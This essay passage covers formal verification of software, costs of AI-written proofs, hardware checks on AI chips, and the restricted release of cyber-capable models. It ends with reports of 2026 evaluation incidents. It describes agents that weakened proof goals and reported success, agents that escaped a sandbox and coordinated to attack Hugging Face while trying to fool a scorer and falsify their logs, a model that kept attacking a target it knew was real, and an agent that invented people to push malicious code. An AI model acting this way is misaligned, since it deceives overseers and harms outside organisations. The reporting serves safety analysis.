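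Buterin thinks verification works best when the goal is much simpler than the program. One project he describes, evm-asm, rewrites the engine that runs Ethereum's programs in assembly language, which is very fast but hard for people to read. The plan is to prove that this version behaves exactly like a slower, readable one, so people need to understand only the readable one. But any flaw in the readable version will also be in the fast one. The human reader's role is already shrinking. In an exchange that opens zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, the developer Yoichi Hirai says he makes 200 to 600 changes a day, often by approving them on his phone.

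### How verified software has failed

Buterin gives his own list of failures:

- In 1979 Michael Rabin designed an encryption method and proved that reading its messages was as hard as factoring a large number. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that the same property made the method collapse if an attacker could get someone to decrypt messages of the attacker's choice.
- CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. In 2011 researchers reported that it could produce a number too large for the space reserved for it, because its developers had assumed that another program would catch this. In a later variant, a rare instruction came out as a different one.
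- Libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, produced different keys and signatures on different machines from the same input. In a related library, a malformed message could crash the program.
- Hardware can leak a secret key through small changes in its use of electricity, even if the encryption is mathematically perfect.

He says the compiler and library failures happened because the developers had verified only part of the code or had forgotten to specify an important property.

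The libcrux examples come from Nadim Kobeissi, whose paper *Verification Theatre* (2026) presents 13 flaws in Cryspen's libraries. One of them caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. Nine of the 13 were in unverified code. Cryspen acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it has not verified all of libcrux, and says that it documents what it has proved. This is a reasonable answer for those nine, if users read the documentation. The other four are harder to excuse, because they were in the specifications and proofs. The count can't show whether verification was worthwhile, since nobody knows how many flaws the libraries would have had without it.

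A proof can also be about the wrong program. A second paper by Kobeissi, *Verification Facade* (2026), reports that the tool that translates libcrux-style code into the language of the proof can change the code's meaning. The checker can then correctly approve a proof that doesn't apply to the code people actually run.

A further problem is that an AI agent may weaken the statement it was asked to prove, because that can be easier than proving it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote and verified a large collection of security software at the German company secunet. When one agent couldn't prove some requirements, it inserted instructions to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents began marking code as exempt from proof. Similarly, a model Buterin used replaced the statement he had asked it to prove. A safe set-up therefore has to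 compare the final statement with the original and reject any new assumptions, which ordinary software can do.

Philipp's collection also contained honest mistakes that no proof had covered. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two items in the formula for making encryption keys. All the proofs passed, but when he tested the program against OpenSSH, a widely used alternative, the connection seemed to start normally and then the first encrypted message failed. The proofs had ruled out crashes and memory errors, but nobody had specified that the formula must match the standard. Buterin's remedy is to express the same intention in several ways, such as tests, proofs and a second version of the program, and check that they agree.

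### What AI-written proofs cost

Verification has remained rare because it takes so much human labour. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) reports that the proofs for the CompCert compiler took 6 person-years and were eight times as long as the compiler itself. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took 22 person-years.

AI has made individual proofs much easier to produce. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) removed the human proofs from 849 tasks taken from verified systems written in Rust and asked AI agents to write new ones. In the normal version, the agents could use the experts' lemmas, which are smaller results that help prove a larger one. In a harder version of 460 tasks, they had to find their own. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 100 theorems from open-source projects, using an agent they had designed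 for proofs.

| Task | Model | Success rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zhou and colleagues, theorems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.8% | $0.014 |
| Zhou and colleagues, theorems | GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | $0.52 |
| Yang and colleagues, with experts' lemmas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.65 |
| Yang and colleagues, without lemmas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | $52 |
| Yang and colleagues, hardest project without lemmas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | $96 |

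The two studies' prices aren't directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues' tasks were mostly short and their cost figures cover only theorems that both their agent and the comparison agent solved. But within their study, the cheap model did almost as well as one that cost about 36 times as much. At $13.65 each, 4,000 proofs would cost about $55,000, far less than 22 years of expert work, although that price excludes writing the specifications and lemmas.

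The strongest models still do better on longer proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 all 4,257 lemmas from the core of Iris, a framework for proving things about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Opus 4.7 proved them all, with up to 30 retries allowed for each. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 also proved all of a set of 40 lemmas with short proofs, but took about seven times as long. It often failed on proofs of more than about fifty lines, while Opus 4.7 completed some of over two hundred.

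The Iris proofs are public, so memorisation is a worry. However, Kan and colleagues' agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and Opus 4.5 succeeded on 93% of the tasks that Yang and colleagues took from an operating system that was not public when testing began.

Verifying a whole program is harder than writing a single proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs for each of 43 software projects. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, proved 87.3% of all the specifications but finished only 27 projects. Even one missing proof can leave a serious flaw undetected. The unfinished proofs tended to depend on facts about the whole program that the agent had not discovered. In some projects, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct, so a verified program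 may need more computing power.

Philipp spent about six hours supervising the AI's version of one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. He estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less labour than verification by hand, but this rests on a single comparison. For most of the software, the proofs showed only that it wouldn't crash or misuse memory, not that it would do the right thing.

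None of these experiments can show whether people will adopt verified software. Yang and colleagues started with systems whose developers had already written careful specifications, but most old software has none. To replace a hospital's twenty-year-old booking system, someone would first have to work out what it is supposed to do, including odd behaviour that staff now rely on. The hospital would then have to install the verified replacement, and many organisations are slow to install even a small patch.

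### How much proof-writing advances general AI

In these studies, better general models were also better at proofs. Kan and colleagues used an ordinary coding agent, without special training in proofs, to prove all 318 theorems in a library where an earlier system designed for proofs had managed about one in eight. A company could therefore cite verification as a reason to train a stronger general model, which is the fourth level of reliance.

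Proof-writing can also help to train general models, because the checker supplies a reliable reward without a person having to mark the answers. A developer can give a model a theorem, let it attempt many proofs, and train it to favour the approaches that succeed. Kan and colleagues' method of deleting human proofs and asking an AI to rebuild them would turn any verified library into thousands of training exercises. Yang and colleagues have published their tasks and full records of the models' attempts, which AI companies could also use for training.

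AI developers probably gain little from software verification that mathematics doesn't already offer them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians have been adding the prime number theorem to Lean's library, and reports that they can now trust AI-written proofs of lemmas without worrying about invented steps. Their work gives developers more checkable problems, and AI mathematics would probably advance almost as fast without any software verification. Software proofs could still add something, because they involve long programs with many connected parts, and practice on them might make a model a better programmer. None of the studies above trained a model on software proofs and then measured its other abilities, so the size of any such benefit is unknown.

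A finished proof that a program is safe favours defenders, but the skill of writing one can also help attackers. When an attempted proof fails, the tool may produce an input that breaks the program. An attacker could run the same process on someone else's code to look for flaws.

Defenders can reduce their reliance on frontier AI by splitting proofs into small steps. Kan and colleagues' agent proved 90.3% of lemmas on the first attempt in Lean, compared with 75.5% in Iris, where the matching lemmas were larger. If experts or a strong model planned the proof once, cheap models could do much of the remaining work. Buterin recommends Leanstral, an open-weight model adapted for Lean, which runs slowly on his laptop. He finds it slightly less effective than the larger DeepSeek 4 Pro but still very useful. Using it falls between the first two levels of reliance, so it creates little tension with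 the AI exception.

### Checks on AI hardware

A proof can secure the software around an AI, but specifying "this AI will not harm people" is far harder than specifying a withdrawal. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification but has seen many papers that substantially overclaim. Limits on AI itself may have to work through the machines that run it, and engineers have proposed three kinds of check.

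Location checks would show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look closer only if somebody copies its key to another device.

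Workload checks would show what the chip is doing. The simplest kind counts calculations and compares the total with the amount a licence allows. In a more detailed scheme, described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the operator would declare whether a job is training a model or running one, and where in memory the model and data are. The hardware would then issue a certificate about the job. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work to check that they get the same result.

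A chip with permission checks would stop working unless it regularly received a valid digital signature, as in Buterin's soft pause. Phones already check similar signatures before installing updates.

Hardware checks need hardly any frontier AI, since they rely on cryptography, clocks and counters. They suit d/acc unusually well because people could build them without advancing the technology they are meant to limit. Formal verification could also help, because the software that enforces a limit inside a chip can be small and have a simple purpose, which is the kind of program Buterin wants in the secure core.

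Hardware checks are much less developed than software proofs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for calculations, memory use and power, as well as a protected area that could support location checks. But nobody has combined these parts into a complete system that can withstand an owner who wants to cheat. The report cites an assessment that checks built into chips have low technological readiness and no working prototypes. One proposal would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip, though that processor would be a single point of failure.

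Cheating is easier here than in most computer security because the owner has physical possession of the machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an attack in which an operator mixes altered chips with unaltered ones. The altered chips pass data without recording it, so every unaltered chip can issue a true certificate while the cluster as a whole does forbidden work. A laboratory demonstration with a few chips might not reveal this problem.

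Even a perfect prototype would leave open whether governments would require it, whether armies would accept it in their own machines, and what the limit should be. The last question is the hardware version of the specification problem.

Some checks could start before the new chips exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could read the code running on AI chips, which would take far less research than building a tamper-proof processor. But the companies and countries being inspected would have to let outsiders see some of their most valuable secrets.

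## The field record of giving defenders the strongest models first

Until hardware can enforce limits on AI, the companies that train frontier models decide who may use them. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI gave their strongest cyber models to selected defenders first. These restricted releases are meant to separate defence from attack by limiting who can use the model and by giving it to defenders before attackers can get it.

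### Two ways of choosing defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 partners Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic also promised $100 million in usage credits for partners and open-source developers, according to The News' *Project Glasswing explained*. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

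Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. It planned a general release once it had developed such safeguards, but gave no date. In the meantime, security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to use its weaker public models with some safeguards removed.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which began in May, gives more people access but sorts them into tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models that refuse less often, for work such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can help authorised testers build working attacks. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires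 legal undertakings. Individual users also need a physical security key.

OpenAI's current terms are stricter for its newer models. Any adult can apply for Blue, but only businesses can apply for Red, and paying doesn't guarantee approval. Ordinary users get GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards that block advanced cyber requests. Blue approval alone doesn't lift this block, because the user's organisation must also have Red. The newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

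OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on, completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without. Blue approval therefore makes almost no difference for the work that looks most like attacking, which in practice requires Red approval.

The two models differ much less in skill. The cyber model did better on one test of building exploits, but Sol did better at finding and reporting flaws and on a harder exploit test with the standard step limit. Red therefore probably helps defenders mostly by refusing fewer requests. This means OpenAI doesn't need to build a separate frontier model for defenders, but anyone who gets past Sol's refusals gets most of the same skill.

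### What people found and what they fixed

The best result so far comes from Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A more thorough search the second time could explain some of the increase. Mozilla was well placed to fix the flaws because it controls the code, employs engineers to repair it and can send updates directly to users' browsers.

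By late May, Anthropic's partners had reportedly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Outsiders couldn't confirm these figures because Anthropic withheld most of the details, following the industry's usual practice of waiting up to 90 days before publishing a flaw.

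Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. The last two rows are not strictly a subset of the rows above, because Anthropic sent some reports to developers without reviewing them.

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---:|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
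| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to developers | 530 |
| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that developers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. It also admitted a more basic problem, which was that volunteer developers were overloaded and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. It said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but 455 of the 530 were still unpatched, so the average for all of them will be longer unless nearly all the unpatched ones were reported very recently.

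Meanwhile, businesses using Claude Security, a tool that runs on the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these businesses repairing their own code. It doesn't say how severe the flaws were, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. Still, having staff who can repair the code may matter more than having the strongest model. That is encouraging for d/acc, since these businesses relied on an existing model.

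In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared Anthropic's claims with its public records. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's developers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3% that way.

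By 2 November, the total had grown to 37,966 findings, but the ledger listed only 217 (0.6%) as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That percentage is unfair to Anthropic because most of the findings had not reached a developer. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 4,866 reports that developers had received and were still open, so a fairer figure is that about 4% of the reports had led to fixes.

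The ledger probably omits some repairs. Garrity counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. But even if developers had fixed all 442, those fixes would cover less than a tenth of the reports they had received.

In October Anthropic said it still didn't have enough people to check its findings. It launched a scanner that open-source developers can run themselves, and it had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to developers who had asked for all its findings. Both measures shift the work of checking from Anthropic to the developers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counts as published, he had rejected 19, confirmed 6 as low-severity flaws and not yet decided on 9. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real. Results from one project can't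 disprove that, but they show how much work unchecked findings can create.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was sceptical of Anthropic's publicity but took the danger seriously. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, May 2026), he pointed out that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 had similar abilities. He also suspected that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it was too expensive to offer to everyone, and then presented the limit as a virtue. He expects the danger to increase at first, because many systems can't be patched and finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them. He expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because AI will remove flaws as people write the software.

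Bruce Schneier became more suspicious after reading Anthropic's May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he wrote that almost nothing had been patched, that something was fishy about the data, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

### How long the head start lasts

Defenders lose their lead in stages. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, so defenders had almost no lead over attackers who could get round OpenAI's safeguards. They had longer before attackers could download a similar model and remove its safeguards completely.

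AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that second gap in July 2026. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February on short cyber tasks, and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on simulated network attacks. AISI found similar results for DeepSeek V4-Pro on the short tasks and put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate for GLM-5.3, based on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI.

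If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that open models might not repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump so quickly. The lead also varies by skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts. In 41 exploit-building tests, it never gained full control of a browser, while the leading American models did so in 20.

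Restricted release may lengthen the lead. A White House adviser had accused Kimi's developer of training the model on answers from an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain Kimi's weakness at exploits, because they block the most advanced cyber answers and so leave none to copy. If so, the filters protect against imitation as well as direct misuse, but this explanation depends on an unproven accusation.

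To be useful, the lead has to cover finding a flaw, checking it, writing a patch and installing it. A simple formula estimates the share of machines still exposed when the lead ends:

share exposed = 0.5^((L − d) / m)

L is the lead in days, d is the day the patch is ready, and m is the median number of days before machines receive it. The formula assumes that the same fraction of the unpatched machines installs the patch each day.

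Suppose defenders take 60 days to find, check and report a flaw, and developers then take two weeks to prepare a patch, which is the average Anthropic gives. The patch is ready on day 74. Most of the installation times below come from Microsoft, as reported in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*. Where Microsoft says "more than" a month, ten weeks or a year, the table uses the lower limit. The 107-day figure is the median Moody's found for flaws not known to have been attacked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*.

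| System | Median days to install | Exposed after a 4-month lead | Exposed after a 7-month lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Windows workstations | 14 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Windows servers | 31 | 34% | 4% |
| Linux servers | 70 | 62% | 25% |
| Moody's median across organisations | 107 | 73% | 41% |
| Network appliances | 365 | 91% | 77% |

A seven-month lead is enough to patch most office computers, but not the appliances that connect a company to the internet. As in Lohn and Jackson's model, installing patches faster would help more than releasing them slightly sooner. With a four-month lead, getting the patch a month sooner would reduce the exposed share of Linux servers from 62% to 46%, while halving the installation time would reduce it to 39%.

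The table is optimistic in two ways. First, it underestimates how long the slowest machines take to patch. SecurityBrief Asia reports that machines studied by the security company Acronis took a median of 7.7 days to install Microsoft's patches. By the formula, 90% of machines should have had them within about 26 days, but this took 38.6 days. Second, the table assumes that a patch exists. Nearly seven months after Glasswing launched, its ledger listed only about 4% of reported flaws as fixed. If nobody has written a patch, every affected machine is exposed when the lead ends.

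Publishing a patch also starts a much shorter race between attackers and the organisations that need to install it. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 on 43 serious flaws that attackers began to use in the third quarter of 2026. On average, the attacks began three days after the flaw became public. This average doesn't apply to flaws in general, since most are never attacked, but three days is far less time than most organisations need to install a patch.

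Public bodies are likely to remain exposed longest. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports on 1,293 customers of Detectify, which scans internet-facing systems. Public bodies fixed only 8.3% of serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 30.6% for financial firms. Detectify's chief executive blames old systems, slow purchasing, unclear ownership and services that staff can't easily take offline, and a better model for finding flaws would solve none of these problems.

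New frontier models can give defenders another head start, but they also add to defenders' work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two models, with their safeguards off, broke into a simulated network much better protected than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't scan, patch or monitor effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

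Few organisations can work that fast. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median time to patch flaws already under attack rose from 32 to 43 days in Verizon's latest annual study. Alex Pinto, who co-wrote the study, called patching faster "impossible" at the current volume and recommended limiting what attackers can reach, for example by dividing up networks.

### Gatekeepers and decentralisation

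Restricting a model's release gives defenders a head start that open release would end, but it relies on the kind of central gatekeeper that d/acc is meant to avoid.

The best argument for the gate is that a company can undo its decisions. It can ban a customer, improve a safeguard or release the model later. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". So a company has a good reason to wait if it is unsure how dangerous its model is.

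Supporters of open release can answer that depending on a company weakens a defence. People can run an open-weight model privately, without sending their code to its developer, and nobody else can switch it off or change it during an emergency. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used open-weight models to fight off a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model was also weaker.

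Vetting applicants for access also tends to favour large organisations. When OpenAI reviews an application, it considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This is a sensible way to protect many people with few approvals, since fixing a flaw in a popular browser helps all its users, while a village clinic mostly protects itself. But the clinic may need help more. Moody's expects smaller companies to become more attractive targets as AI makes attacks cheaper, and a clinic denied access to the model can't easily hire specialists instead.

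Small organisations can still benefit without access to the model. Anyone can install a Firefox update, even if Mozilla used a restricted model to write it. OpenAI also lets companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber abilities into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Neither helps much with a booking system that a contractor wrote for one clinic fifteen years ago. To secure that system, the clinic or a local contractor would need direct access to a model.

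The case for the gate is therefore strongest for widely used software whose owners can fix flaws quickly and deliver the fixes automatically. A temporary monopoly on the tool then produces a patch that everyone can share, so d/acc gives up relatively little decentralisation. The case is weaker for software maintained by volunteers, because the lead can run out before they have dealt with the reports. Open release wouldn't solve their problem either, because they already lack the time to check the reports they have and write fixes.

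A supporter of d/acc could more easily accept limits on who can use a model if the company published its criteria, let rejected applicants appeal to someone independent, and set a date for reviewing the limits. OpenAI explains in Daybreak's terms who may apply, but it still makes the final decision.

### Attacks that didn't happen

Giving defenders the strongest models first is meant to prevent attacks, but counts of flaws don't measure how many attacks were prevented. Occasionally a defender can see that an attack was stopped. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after somebody had broken into a customer's email. But when Mozilla repairs a flaw that no attacker has found, it can't tell whether the repair prevented an attack, because there might not have been one anyway.

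Garrity found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%, and he takes this as evidence against the project's alarming publicity. But by Microsoft's count, attackers have used about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws published in all software since 1999, or 0.5%. Attackers have used the flaws credited to Anthropic at about the same rate, although they have had less time to do so. The low rate can't show whether attackers had no interest in these flaws or defenders fixed them in time.

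Records of attacks are just as ambiguous. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and said the feared wave of AI-driven exploitation had not arrived. Verizon's figure is much higher, at 32% of break-ins that used a software flaw, but its data include Anthropic's records of people misusing Claude. Even if Rapid7's figure is right, it could be low because restricted release is working or because criminals are doing well enough with older methods.

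The records also don't show what defenders would have found without Mythos Preview. Developers had patched 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. Some may be repeats of its own findings, but Garrity thinks long delays make it more likely that someone else finds a flaw first. Where others also found the flaw, the model gained defenders a few weeks at most. Other flaws might have stayed hidden for years, as a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD had.

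Anthropic could learn more from its backlog. It can't check every finding at once, so it could choose by lottery which of several similar projects to help first, then compare them. Attacks would be too rare to be a useful measure, since at a rate of 0.5%, only about five flaws in each group of 1,000 would be attacked. But Anthropic could measure how often someone else finds and reports the same flaws while they are still in the backlog. That would give a rough estimate of how much time the model gains for defenders.

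## Incidents during the training and testing of cyber-capable models

Before a company can decide who should get a model, it has to find out how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. Testers usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, because otherwise they would mostly be measuring the filters. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI took unauthorised action against real organisations. In the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, this led to break-ins.

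### How a test became an attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case involved ExploitGym, the test of 898 known flaws on which Mythos Preview had done well. OpenAI was using it to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could fetch software packages from a shared store inside OpenAI's network.

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to ordinary training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an internal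 team noticed around the same time.

OpenAI then missed several chances to stop the agents. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Engineers discovered that an intruder had administrator control, rebuilt the store and blocked the routes they knew about. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet.

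OpenAI later invited two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which found an improvised message board in the store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Some became coordinators and assigned work to the others.

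On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. About 700 agents joined the attack. They gained administrator access to parts of the company's internal systems and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July most of the agents abruptly stopped, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later.

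Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about their attack on its own systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial AI models, whose safeguards couldn't distinguish them from attackers. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 events. They found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. An existing model that the defenders controlled was more useful for this work than a stronger one that blocked their requests.

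### What the agents were trying to achieve

Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), said that the agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's August report also describes them as trying to find solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work. It reconstructs their reasoning like this:

1. To pass, an agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. For many agents this was impossible, because the flaw didn't give access to the code.
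2. Within hours, agents worked out how the test generated its codes, so they could produce the right one without breaking into anything.
3. After reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code and reject this shortcut.
4. They looked for a way to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how it worked.

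OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because a stolen solution is of little use when a task has no solution. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Still, the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim, and some did download private test data.

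METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries. The faked entries it found were all small experiments.

This investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from omissions it notes. The investigators had only six days on site and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

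### Break-ins at Anthropic and an attempt at AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which its models broke into a total of three real organisations. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

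The three models behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional one in the test. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that this might be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated.
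- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That is reasonable where the model had a false belief about its surroundings, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after its own observations had corrected that belief. Anthropic also notes that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

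AISI deliberately left internet access open in its own test so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

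### How common such incidents are

Anthropic's rate of about 0.004% (six runs in 141,006) and AISI's rate of 8.2% (10 in 122) can't be directly compared as measures of danger. Anthropic counted successful break-ins across many kinds of test, whereas AISI counted attempts in a single challenge with open internet access. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

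OpenAI hasn't published the total number of agents it launched. If it launched at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Contact with other agents may have made agents much more likely to join. Selection must explain part of the difference, however, because agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat.

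Nobody knows how many tests have taken place across the industry or how many went wrong. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations whose tests failed, and companies that don't check their records won't find incidents to report. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two companies' disclosures don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is real.

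### The risk in testing itself

These tests caused some of the harm they were supposed to help prevent. Even a low failure rate matters when developers run so many of them. If each run has a probability p of starting a separate incident, the chance of at least one incident in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs give a probability of about 0.00002 per run. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident would be 19% in 10,000 similar runs and 88% in 100,000, assuming that the runs are independent and nobody fixes the causes.

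Cancelling the tests would have drawbacks too. A company that doesn't know what its model can do can't sensibly decide whether to restrict it, and somebody else may discover those capabilities after release. The tests at OpenAI also had an accidental benefit, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software behind the store, and OpenAI reported them to the software's developer.

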